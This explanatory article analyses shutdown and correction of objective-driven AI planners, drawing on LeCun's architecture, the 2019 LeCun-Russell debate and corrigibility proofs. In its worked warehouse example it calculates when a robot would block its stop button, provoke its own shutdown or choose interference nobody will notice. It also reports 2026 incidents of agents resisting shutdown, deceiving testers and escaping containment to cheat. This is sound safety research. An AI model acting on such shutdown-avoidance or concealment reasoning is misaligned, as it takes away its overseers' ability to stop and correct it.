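# Shutdown and correction of AI planners with fixed objectives

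## Planners that minimize a fixed cost, and what it means to stop or correct them

An objective-driven planner is an AI system that chooses its actions while it runs by predicting where different sequences of actions would lead, computing a cost for each predicted outcome, and carrying out the beginning of the sequence with the lowest cost. Control engineers have worked on this principle since the 1950s, under the name model-predictive control. The best-known proposal to build general AI this way comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, former chief AI scientist at Meta's research lab, and now executive chairman of AMI Labs.

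LeCun expects to make such systems safe by adding terms called guardrails to the cost, so that harmful plans score badly. One guardrail could penalize the machine for continuing to work after a person has told it to stop. People disagree about whether that would be enough. The machine can predict and score futures in which somebody shuts it down, so its search might favor plans that keep people away from the stop button, or plans that get the button pressed, if those score better.

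### The modules

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent made of six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings. The world model predicts the next state from the current state and an imagined action, as LeCun explains in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Its predictions use an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable detail, so a model of a street would include a car's position but not the movement of every leaf. The actor proposes sequences of actions and improves them. A short-term memory stores states along with their costs.

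The cost module computes a single number, which LeCun calls the energy and describes as the agent's level of "discomfort". The module has two parts. One, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired. For a robot, it might rise with overheating, a low battery or excessive force on a limb, and LeCun would also include social drives, such as a cost for human pain. Learning cannot alter the intrinsic cost, and LeCun wants to rule out outside modification too, to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The other part, the critic, does learn. It retrieves past states from memory, along with the intrinsic costs that followed them, and learns to predict those costs from the states. The agent can then estimate, with little computation, costs that lie further ahead than it can practically simulate.

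Each part is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

Here $s$ is a state, the $IC_i$ are intrinsic cost terms, and the $TC_j$ are the critic's trainable cost terms. The sixth module, the configurator, prepares the other five for the current task, which includes setting the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$.

### The planning problem

In later lectures LeCun divides the cost by purpose. The slides of LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, distinguish a task objective, which measures how far the world is from the goal, from guardrail objectives, which they define as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". Putting this division together with the weights of the 2022 paper gives the planning problem:

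$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ C_{\text{task}}(s_t) + \sum_i w_i\, G_i(s_t) \Big], \qquad s_t = \text{Pred}(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The planner looks for the actions $a_0$ to $a_{T-1}$ that minimize the total. $T$ is the planning horizon, the number of steps the planner predicts. $\text{Pred}$ is the world model, $C_{\text{task}}$ is the task cost, and each $G_i$ is a guardrail cost with weight $w_i$. In the slides, the guardrails apply to every state on the way but the task cost applies only to the final state, which is equivalent to setting the earlier task costs to zero here.

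Guardrails in this formula are weighted penalties, so a plan that violates one can still win if it reduces the other terms enough. The slides of LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, also refer to accomplishing a task "subject to safety guardrails", which sounds more like a hard constraint that no plan may violate. The two readings converge as a weight $w_i$ grows very large, but at ordinary weights they can lead to different plans.

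The formula also assumes a predictable world. When an action can have several outcomes, the planner in the 2024 slides can minimize either their average cost or the cost of the worst one. Whether a stop request will come is one such uncertainty.

### One cycle of planning

Suppose a robot has to carry a crate to a loading dock. Perception estimates where the robot, the crate and nearby people are. The actor proposes some sequences of movements, and the world model predicts the states that each would produce. The cost module adds up the cost of those states. The actor then changes the sequences to lower the total and runs them through the world model again, repeating this until the improvement levels off. The robot doesn't move until this loop ends. It then performs the first action or the first few, stores the result in memory, looks at the world again, and makes a new plan.

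Existing robots and simulations do all this on a small scale. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) gives the settings for a planner in a simple simulated environment with two rooms. The planner draws 300 candidate sequences of five actions each, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, draws 300 new ones that resemble those 30, and goes through 30 such rounds. A single decision therefore rests on 9,000 imagined futures. Engineers call this search the cross-entropy method. The cost of a candidate is the squared distance between the state it is predicted to end in and the goal:

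$$\text{cost} = \|\hat{z}_T - z_{\text{goal}}\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{z}_T$ is the world model's representation of the final state and $z_{\text{goal}}$ the representation of a picture of the finished job.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of search on a real robot arm, with world models of up to 8 billion parameters. An operator supplies one image of the desired end state, and planning a sequence of movements takes several seconds with the largest model. The cost it minimizes is again only a distance to the goal image, so the planner implements the task part of LeCun's formula without the guardrail part.

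Replanning matters for shutdown because a stop request can affect the planner's calculation both before and after someone presses the button. After a press, the next cycle starts from a state in which the button is down, and the planner is not bound by its earlier plan. If the world model covers the button and the people near it, the planner also accounts for a possible press within its horizon in earlier cycles.

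### A cost computed at run time and a cost used only in training

Most AI systems instead run a policy, a function that maps the present situation directly to an action. An objective shaped the policy during training, but the trained system no longer has to compute that objective. LeCun's 2022 paper calls this direct route Mode-1 and planning Mode-2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow systems of thought. The 2026 slides place agents built on language models in Mode-1, describing them as unable to imagine the effects of their actions. That distinction is probably too sharp, because LeCun grants in the conversation with Manyika that some language systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best, which he counts as a primitive form of search.

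A policy does what its training has instilled, while a planner does what its cost and predictions together favor. Results in *RoboJEPA* fit this distinction. Zholus and colleagues compared their planner with $\pi_{0.5}$, a policy that takes written instructions. The policy succeeded in 53% of attempts to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, but never succeeded at just lifting one. The planner with the largest world model succeeded in 27% of pick-and-place attempts and 50% of lifting attempts. The researchers suspect that the policy had seen too few examples of the word "lift" in training, a problem that does not affect a planner working from a goal image. They warn against reading the figures as a contest, since the two systems received their goals in different forms and had different training.

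Given a planner's cost function and world model, one can in principle calculate in advance whether blocking the stop button would yield a lower cost than leaving it alone. This isn't possible for a trained policy, because its training objective is only a clue to its behavior, so one has to test the policy or examine its internals. Mathematical arguments about costs therefore apply directly to planners. They apply to trained policies only to the extent that training has made them act as if they were minimizing a cost.

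The agent in LeCun's 2022 paper would both plan and act from learned policies. Because planning is slow, the agent would train policies to imitate its own best plans. Such a policy chooses actions without using the world model or the cost, so a guardrail influences those actions only through the plans that the policy learned from.

### What is fixed and what is not

From here on, a planner has a fixed objective if its cost function does not change while it is acting, whatever people do or say. The cost function assigns a number to each predicted state. It can stay fixed while nearly everything else about the planner varies.

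The agent updates its estimate of the state with each observation and rebuilds its plan every cycle. In LeCun's design, the world model can also keep learning by comparing its predictions with what happened. Some current systems are more rigid. The robotic planner in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) keeps its world model frozen once deployed, so only its observations and plans change.

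The task can also change. An operator can give the arm in *RoboJEPA* a new job by giving it a new goal image, without changing the rule "minimize the distance to the goal image". This is harmless between jobs. It is harder to deal with if someone wants to change the goal partway through a job, or if the configurator can lower the weight on a guardrail, because the cost that the planner minimizes then depends on who controls those inputs.

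A planner with a fixed objective receives a stop request as an observation, like a blocked aisle or a dropped crate. The request does not change the objective, so it affects the search only if the cost function already contains a term that depends on it.

### What it means to accept correction

The standard term for the desired behavior is corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four minimum requirements. The agent must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

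This is a broad list, so the same paper also isolates a smaller problem about a single button. The agent's utility function should make it shut down when someone presses the button. It should give the agent no incentive to prevent the press and none to bring it about. Any new agents it builds should obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise the agent should get on with its normal goals. (Utility is cost with the sign reversed. The forum post *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* makes the corresponding point about LeCun's summed costs, which are mathematically equivalent to the rewards of reinforcement learning. Results about agents that maximize utility therefore carry over to planners that minimize cost.)

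*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives a shorter statement of the problem, which requires an agent that shuts down when the button is pressed, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last requirement, the problem would be trivial, because an agent that never does anything is easy to switch off. Thornley adds that if safe agents are useless, developers may choose to build useful ones that nobody can shut down.

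These definitions bundle together four demands that a planner can meet or fail separately.

The first is to stop when asked. This concerns what the planner chooses to do after the request arrives, and it is easy to engineer in simple machines.

The second is that the planner does not act beforehand to prevent the request. A robot might power down when it sees the button pressed, yet have spent the morning stacking pallets in front of the button. A planner has a prevention incentive when plans that make a stop request less likely or less effective have a lower predicted cost. Not everything that lowers the chance of a stop is suspect, since a robot that drives carefully will also be stopped less often. Soares and colleagues make a similar point about an agent whose extra work on safety reassures its programmers.

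Third, the planner should not provoke the stop request. It has an incentive to do so when plans that make a stop more likely have a lower cost, and it might do damage to get itself switched off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) omits this requirement because it may not be bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. That seems right for honest warnings, and the original criteria even include reporting broken safety equipment, which could well lead to a shutdown. The argument is less persuasive for a robot that rams a shelf because being stopped lowers its cost.

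The fourth demand is that the planner accept a changed objective. The criteria of Soares and colleagues include this, since they cover altering the system as well as turning it off, but Thornley's three parts do not. Correction arguably differs in kind from shutdown, because a stopped machine makes no more plans, while a corrected one goes on acting, perhaps against its earlier goal.

### A robot in a warehouse

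A small example allows proposals to be compared numerically. A warehouse robot has one job to finish, and it incurs a cost of 10 if the job is left undone and 0 if it is done. A supervisor can press a stop button, and does so with probability 0.2 if the robot leaves the button alone.

Events run in three steps, following the model in *Corrigibility*. First, the robot chooses among three options from Thornley for how to act toward the button. It can leave the button alone, so that the probability of a press stays at 0.2; try to prevent the press, say by parking a pallet across the aisle, which lowers the probability; or try to cause it, say by swerving at the shelves, which raises it. Next, the supervisor either presses the button or doesn't, and the robot observes which. Finally, the robot either carries on and is certain to finish the job, or shuts down and leaves it undone.

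This example assumes that the robot's world model has these probabilities right, that its planning horizon extends to the end of the job, and that it minimizes average cost. Any of these assumptions could be false for a real robot. The 10 has no unit, and multiplying every cost by the same positive number would not change the robot's choices, so only the relative sizes of the costs matter.

Three quantities are still unspecified: the guardrail cost for carrying on after a stop request, the effort it takes to block the aisle or swerve at the shelves, and any cost or credit that the designers attach to the shutdown itself, on top of the 10 for the unfinished job. We can test the fourth demand by having the supervisor's button install a new cost function, such as one that puts the cost of 10 on a different job, instead of switching the robot off.

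## The case that safety terms in the objective are enough

LeCun's approach implies that designers can solve the shutdown problem simply by setting the guardrail penalty for working after a stop request so high that stopping always scores better. Once the supervisor has pressed the button, the warehouse robot's next search would rank shutting down above finishing the job. LeCun has defended such safety terms since at least 2019, mostly in public arguments with other AI researchers.

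### Guardrails at every decision

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that people would not manage to keep smarter machines submissive, and that developers should instead give AI something like maternal instincts. Yann LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own idea. He would hardwire machines to act only "towards completing objectives we give them", with guardrails limiting how they do so (midian182, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*). He named submission to humans and empathy as the key guardrails. He would also add many simpler ones, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm around near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). He thinks of all these guardrails as the machine's equivalent of instincts.

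Hinton and LeCun agree less than LeCun's reply suggests. Hinton had just dismissed submission as a safeguard because, he said, smarter systems would find "all sorts of ways to get around that", but LeCun put it at the top of his list.

The best argument for LeCun's approach is that a planner computes its guardrail costs for every candidate plan before it acts, in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. Developers who train a language model to behave well, by contrast, have to hope that the good behavior carries over to situations they didn't think of. If a supervisor presses the stop button while a robot is in an aisle it has never visited, the penalty for carrying on is the same as anywhere else. Designers can also read, test and rewrite the term that sets this penalty. The safeguard still depends on the robot noticing the press and correctly predicting what its actions will lead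 to.

A machine restricted to actions that serve its objective can still be hard to stop. If its objective is to deliver a crate, parking a pallet in front of the stop button might serve that objective. Only the guardrails can rule that out, so the safety case depends on them.

### The coffee robot

In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that people who fear an AI takeover are confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate. They gave the example of orangutans, which are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and whose females do not seek dominance. They also argued that animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so the intelligence of AI systems can serve whatever goals people choose.

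*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the long argument that followed when LeCun shared the essay on Facebook. In it, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and author of a widely used AI textbook, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. His example is a small Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent acts step by step and chance partly determines the results. A human in the model has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing that button, although nobody has given it a survival instinct. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as making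 sure they stay switched on.

The essay's point about evolution does not answer this, because Russell's robot protects itself without any drive to survive. Zador objected that killing the human would be a bad plan in reality, where other people might retaliate or might have built robots to protect humans. He added that an all-powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button was optimal in the problem he had defined, and that a robot nobody can switch off is also something to avoid.

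A robot can prevent a stop request without hurting anyone, for instance by shielding its off switch or leaving a pallet in the way. The example therefore holds even though Zador is probably right that violence would seldom be the easiest option.

### Brakes

LeCun did not dispute the logic of the coffee robot. He thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" whose engineers are clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He argued that simple terms in the objective would prevent the behavior that worried Russell. Cars without brakes would kill people too, he wrote, but nobody would have a reason to leave out the brakes. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes an earlier post in which LeCun likened a robot that takes over the world to a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody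 can turn off.

This is a fair reply to the example as Russell gave it. His result holds for a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee, and LeCun wants to build a robot with a different objective. Both can be right, so the remaining question is whether designers can and will write adequate safety terms.

The comparison to brakes fits a switch that cuts the power better than it fits a safety term in a cost function. Brakes slow a car whatever the engine is doing, and a car does not choose its route according to where the driver is likely to brake. A safety term only gives some plans a higher penalty than others, and those plans can include actions the robot takes before anyone asks it to stop.

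Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the 2019 debate, mostly shared LeCun's view. She thought it would be odd to build a machine that could kill people or refuse to be turned off without also giving it priorities that rank a human life above coffee. She considered giving machines such priorities, known as value alignment, a hard but solvable research problem. Richard Mallah answered that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that people have strong incentives to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

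A shutdown guardrail is perhaps the best response to Mallah's worry about caveats. If a machine reliably stops on request, its designers don't have to foresee every kind of harm, because anyone who sees harm coming can shut it down.

Russell answered the question about brakes by saying that people build machines with bad objectives all the time. Under what he calls the standard model of AI, designers assume that the objective is fixed and known, then build a machine to optimize it. One of his examples was social media systems that maximized clicks. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, responded that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this supported his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. LeCun considered this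 normal. He wrote that side effects emerge and people correct them, which is why he also wants designers to be able to add new terms to the objective later.

The Facebook case supports both of them, but it also shows how heavily LeCun's position depends on a shutdown guardrail. Facebook's engineers could replace the objective because the ranking software did nothing to obstruct them. LeCun's plan to correct a badly written objective works only if the machine doesn't prevent this while it is still pursuing that objective. A rule about kitchen knives can fail without disaster if someone can stop the robot, so the shutdown guardrail has to keep working when other guardrails have failed.

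### Self-preservation that ends with the task

LeCun's first reply to the coffee robot example was that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so anybody can turn it off then. This is correct for a job with a definite end. After the warehouse robot has put its crate on the dock, turning it off leaves nothing undone, so it gains nothing by avoiding shutdown. Short, finite jobs are therefore safer than open-ended ones, such as Elliot Olds's example in the thread of making as much money as possible on the stock market. LeCun agreed that open-ended objectives are dangerous, at least in a superintelligent machine with no safeguard terms.

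The argument does not help while the job is under way. A supervisor who sees the crate about to fall on someone needs to stop the robot before it reaches the dock, when stopping incurs a penalty of 10 for the unfinished job. Many useful jobs, such as keeping shelves stocked, also have no natural end.

### Hard-wired terms against instrumental ones

LeCun also claimed that "instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". As evidence, he argued that solitary animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate others. If he is right and the same is true of machines, a hard-wired term for submission should easily outweigh a robot's incentive to stay on, which comes only from its task.

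Orangutans are weak evidence for this. Perhaps they don't seek power because it would gain a solitary animal very little, or because they can't plan that far ahead. Moreover, a planner's subgoals have no value apart from its objective. The value of avoiding a stop is the resulting reduction in expected task cost, so the hard-wired term outweighs it if given a large enough weight.

LeCun's account of the law also seems to conflict with his claim. He wrote in the same thread that laws work by creating instrumental subgoals, so that people who want to avoid punishment acquire the subgoal of not stealing. If laws can keep whole societies in order this way, instrumental subgoals can't be very weak.

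### If the terms fail

Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* includes comments in which LeCun described further defenses in case the safeguards in the objective failed. Heat and the speed of light limit how much computation fits into a given space, so a smarter machine would have to be larger and use more power, which would make it easier to attack. People could also build a second machine whose only purpose is to disable the first. He expected the specialist to win if both had the same resources, just as a virus can kill a person without being able to predict what that person will do.

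Bengio took Russell to be worried that such defensive machines could leave people worse off, because they would carry weapons and their objectives could be wrong too. LeCun answered that they would resemble a police force with authority only over AI systems. Defensive machines are a way to defeat a machine that resists being stopped, but they do not make it accept being stopped, and people would need to be able to switch off the defensive machines as well.

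This view rests on LeCun's expectation that people will survive their mistakes with AI and learn from them. In remarks quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he compares making AI safe to making jetliners reliable, which wasn't easy and took many rounds of refinement. He says that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people but won't wipe out humanity. He repeated the comparison in Seoul in October 2026, saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park, 2026), a report for the Korean outlet iNews24. He added that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a system able to dominate humanity could not appear suddenly.

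Bengio replied in 2019 that as systems become more powerful, each error does more harm and leaves people less time to react. He suggested that part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept, because LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving value alignment, while Russell was not.

### The 2026 dispute over goals

Bengio has since moved much further from LeCun. At the February 2026 AI Impact Summit in Delhi, he described laboratory experiments in which advanced AI systems tried to resist shutdown, deceived people to reach their goals, and behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested, according to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). His alternative is "Scientist AI", a system that would understand and predict the world without having goals. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed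 using such systems as monitors and guardrails for AI agents that have goals.

The blog article *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces a post in which LeCun rejects the idea that a system without an objective can do anything useful. He agrees with Bengio that large language models are intrinsically unsafe, but he thinks this is because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He recommends giving AI systems goals and designing them so that they "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them". He says this design would also force them to respect their guardrails.

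His view of trained systems seems to have changed. In 2019 he told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said that developers trained systems in advance, and that the systems then did their task without regard to any objective, with "no way to spontaneously deviate from the original behavior". By 2026 he treated the lack of an objective as a source of danger. The systems had also changed, since the language models of 2026 do far more varied work than a photo labeler. Still, he now needs explicit objectives for the safety he once thought trained systems had without them.

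A stop request brings the two "musts" into conflict, because the robot with half a delivery to go cannot both fulfill its goal and obey the supervisor. LeCun calls the guardrails "constraints" in this post, which suggests that they are hard constraints and come first. This is the strongest version of his proposal, because no task, however important, could then justify carrying on after a stop request. Bengio would put the safeguard in a separate system that has no task of its own, whereas LeCun would keep it inside the agent, which would use the same search to finish the job and to satisfy the guardrail.

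### The rogue agents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents caused a series of security incidents. In July, for example, agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents and called them "totally preventable" (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed the sandboxes, the isolated computing environments meant to contain the agents, for being "leaky and horribly designed".

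Three weeks earlier, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) had described the incidents differently. In that account, agents had escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection, and had coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. The two accounts are compatible on the cheating, which can be the quickest way to do what somebody has asked for, but they conflict over whether the agents also took up goals of their own.

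If LeCun's reading is correct, it gives some support to Russell, because it would mean that agents doing what people had asked still broke into another company's systems. The incidents are not a test of guardrails in a planner's objective, because the agents ran on language models, which LeCun thinks have no objectives. He points to better containment as the remedy, and containment is separate from the cost function.

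They do bear on his argument about brakes, which relies on designers being too sensible to leave out obvious safeguards. By his own account, a leading AI company ran powerful agents in badly designed sandboxes.

### What a shutdown guardrail must achieve

A guardrail for obeying stop requests is easy to express in symbols. Let $R_t$ be 1 if someone has asked the robot to stop by step $t$, and 0 otherwise. Let $W_t$ be 1 if the robot is still working at that step, and 0 if it has shut down. The guardrail cost is then

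$$G_{\text{stop}}(s_t) = R_t\,W_t$$

which is 1 only when the robot works on after a request. Designers can add this to the total cost with a weight $w_{\text{stop}}$, or they can impose the constraint that it must be 0 at every step. For either version to solve the shutdown problem, three assumptions have to hold.

**The term can be written.** This is plausible for a physical button, because the robot only has to detect whether somebody has pressed it. "Submission to humans" is much vaguer. Designers would have to decide whose requests count, what happens when two people disagree, and whether a worried shout is a stop request. LeCun has argued for this assumption in general terms. He said in the 2019 debate that societies have written objectives for corporations and governments for millennia, and that writing them for machines should be easier because people can modify their firmware. He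 also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that handlers could teach a machine to behave properly without programming every rule. He conceded that designing good objectives is hard.

LeCun suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems, somewhat like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell a generator's images from real ones. Bengio objected that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed one ends up producing a single kind of output. A planner searching for plans that score well on its objective could similarly exploit errors in a learned submission term.

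**The term outweighs the task.** LeCun argued for this with his claim about hard-wired and instrumental drives. The orangutan example doesn't establish it, but designers can largely make it true by choosing the term's weight. In the warehouse example, the robot would stop when asked if carrying on incurred a total penalty above 10. The same weight might be too small for a job with much more at stake, a problem that a hard constraint avoids.

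A safety case that rests on $G_{\text{stop}}$ alone assumes that the robot only has to obey once asked to shut down. Neither LeCun nor Zador stated or defended this assumption in the 2019 debate. The product $R_t W_t$ is 0 when the robot shuts down on request, but it is also 0 when no request arrives. A robot that has blocked the aisle to the button therefore fully satisfies the guardrail, even as a hard constraint, and so would Zador's force field.

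LeCun's general assurances do not address this. In a passage quoted in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, he says that AI systems would have to be "specifically designed" to take over and that "we will obviously design them to not do so". While discussing AI research assistants with Manyika, he predicts that people "will still be their boss" because people will tell AI systems what to work on, but choosing a machine's tasks is different from being able to interrupt them.

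He could reply that real submission includes leaving the button alone, so designers should add a term for that too. This would fit his remark to Russell that such behaviors are "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". But he gave no example of a term against blocking, and it would be harder to write than the one for obeying. A robot affects the chance of a stop request in many ways, including by driving carefully, and the term would have to penalize the pallet in the aisle but not the careful driving.

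## The case that a fixed objective gives a planner reasons to block or provoke its shutdown

A blocked aisle satisfies the shutdown guardrail, but the robot has a reason to block the aisle only if doing so lowers its predicted cost. Critics of fixed objectives argue that it often will, whatever the job is, because the robot can't finish the job once somebody has switched it off.

### Staying switched on as a means to an end

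The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented this argument at an AI conference in March 2008, using the example of a robot that only plays chess. The robot plays no more games once somebody turns it off, so any action that lets this happen has very low utility (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). If it predicts that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it gains by stopping the roboticist permanently, even by murder, because its utility function counts only chess games (Omohundro, 2013, *Rational agents have universal drives*). Omohundro (2016) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that the logic is simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends.

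In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) calls self-protection a "drive", by which he means a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In his account, the tendency follows from calculation, like the behavior of Russell's coffee robot. The condition that drives can be counteracted allows for LeCun's safety terms. Omohundro recommends adding prosocial terms to the utility function, backed by laws and enforcement. He and LeCun agree that a bare task objective is dangerous but differ over how hard the danger is to counteract.

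In an essay for OpenMind, Russell writes that Alan Turing was wrong to rely on the off switch, because a machine with an objective to achieve will tend to protect itself. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, adds that it is difficult to specify objectives completely and correctly for real-world use. When an objective leaves something out and people therefore have reason to switch the machine off, that same objective gives the machine a reason to stop them.

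Soares and colleagues studied an agent whose designers do add a term for shutting down. The agent has one utility function that applies if nobody presses the shutdown button and another, which rewards shutting down, that applies if somebody does. They proved that the agent will accept a loss to prevent the press if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause the press if the reward is too high.

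### Why obedience doesn't remove the reason to block

Suppose that parking a pallet across the aisle takes effort worth 0.5 and reduces the probability of a press from 0.2 to zero. Suppose too that the button cuts the power, so a press always stops the robot and leaves it with the cost of 10 for an unfinished job. The expected costs are then

$$\text{leave the button alone: } 0.2 \times 10 = 2, \qquad \text{block it: } 0.5$$

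and the planner blocks the aisle.

LeCun's guardrail matters when the button only sends a request, which the robot could ignore. With no guardrail, the robot would ignore a press and finish the job. A press would cost it nothing, and blocking would be wasted effort. Now let $w$ be the total penalty for carrying on after a press. After a press, the robot can either carry on and pay $w$ or shut down and incur 10, and it takes the cheaper option. Leaving the button alone therefore has an expected cost of

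$$0.2 \times \min(w, 10)$$

If $w$ is below 2.5, the robot leaves the aisle open but disobeys a button press. Between 2.5 and 10, it blocks the aisle and would also disobey any press that got through. Above 10, it would obey a press, but it still blocks the aisle because blocking lowers the value of its objective by 0.5, while leaving the button alone lowers it by 2.

Raising the penalty to a million doesn't change the result, because a robot that obeys never incurs it. A hard constraint doesn't change the result either, because the robot can also satisfy it by blocking the aisle, which sets back its objective less than obeying would.

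In this version of the example, the guardrail gives the robot a reason to prevent stop requests, which interfere with its objective only because the guardrail makes it obey them. The guardrail is still useful, since a supervisor who reaches the button can stop the robot, but a stronger penalty can't make the button easier to reach.

### When blocking does not pay

Blocking lowers the expected cost only if

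$$(p - p')\,L > e$$

where $p$ is the probability of a press if the robot leaves the button alone, $p'$ the probability after it has interfered, $L$ the cost of an unfinished job, and $e$ the effort. With a press probability of 0.02 and a stake of 10, leaving the button alone costs 0.2 and blocking costs 0.5, so the planner leaves it alone. It would start to block at a stake above 25. A robot with modest jobs, a supervisor who rarely intervenes and a button that is awkward to obstruct may therefore have no prevention incentive at all.

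The risk of discovery can have the same effect. Suppose the supervisor notices the pallet with probability $q$ and then always stops the robot. The expected loss from blocking is then $0.5 + 10q$, which exceeds 2 once $q$ is above 0.15. This supports Zador's point about retaliation. The risk also gives the robot a reason to prefer methods that nobody will notice.

The probability that a supervisor presses the button depends on the robot's plan, so a low probability on ordinary days is only limited reassurance. A supervisor who hardly ever stops the robot might do so nine times out of ten when they see it heading for a walkway full of people. If cutting across the walkway is the only way to finish on time, the robot expects to lose 9 by leaving the button alone, and it gains far more by blocking the button than it would on an ordinary day. The incentive to block the button tends to be strongest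 when people most need it to work.

A planner that minimizes the worst-case cost instead of the average would block the aisle however unlikely a press was, as long as its model allowed for one. Leaving the button alone has a worst-case cost of 10, whereas reliable blocking never costs more than 0.5. Designers might choose worst-case planning to make a robot more careful around people, and the blocking would be an unwelcome side effect.

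### Crediting the robot for stopping

If the robot blocks the button because stopping means a loss, designers could try reducing that loss. They keep the penalty for disobedience above 10 and add a credit $r$, which the robot receives when it shuts down on request. Its loss from a stop is then $10 - r$. Suppose the robot can also provoke a stop by swerving at the shelves, which takes effort worth 0.5 and makes the supervisor certain to press the button. The robot's expected losses for four sizes of credit are as follows, with negative numbers standing for gains.

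| Credit $r$ | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 10.5 | Block |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | Block |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Leave alone |
| 12 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −1.5 | Provoke |

The planner blocks if $r$ is below 7.5, because $0.2(10 - r)$ is then more than 0.5. It provokes a press if $r$ is above 10.625, because $10 - r + 0.5$ is then less than $0.2(10 - r)$. Between these values it leaves the button alone, and it shuts down if someone presses it.

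The lower limit agrees with the proof by Soares and colleagues. They show that an agent will prefer a blocking action whenever its utility from shutting down is below

$$\zeta = v_{\text{block}} - \frac{(1-p)\,\chi}{\delta}$$

Here $v_{\text{block}}$ is the utility of blocking when no press comes, $\chi$ is how much utility blocking loses in that case, and $\delta$ is how much it reduces the probability of a press. For the warehouse robot, the formula gives $-0.5 - (0.8 \times 0.5)/0.2 = -2.5$. The robot therefore blocks unless the credit raises the utility of a stop to $-2.5$, which takes a credit of 7.5.

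Too large a credit may be worse than no credit. At a credit of 12, the warehouse robot swerves at the shelves to get itself stopped. Soares and colleagues warn about this kind of deliberate harm. If the robot could reach the button, it could press that instead, which would be a nuisance but much safer. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that the risk of an agent manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious.

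For a stake of 10, the designers have a fairly comfortable target. The safe band of credits is 3.125 wide, which is 31% of the stake. For a job worth 1,000, the band runs from 997.5 to 1,000.625. It is still 3.125 wide, but this is now only 0.3% of the stake. The general expression for the width,

$$\frac{e}{p\,(1-p)}$$

contains the effort and the press probability but not the stake. Designers who misjudge the value of a job by 1% would be safely inside the band for the small job and outside it for the large one.

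The band also narrows as interference becomes easier. If blocking and provoking each took effort worth 0.05, the band for the stake of 10 would be only 0.3125 wide. Soares and colleagues mention this effect in a footnote. A more capable robot will probably find easier ways to influence its supervisor, so a credit that was safe for an earlier model might not be safe for its successor.

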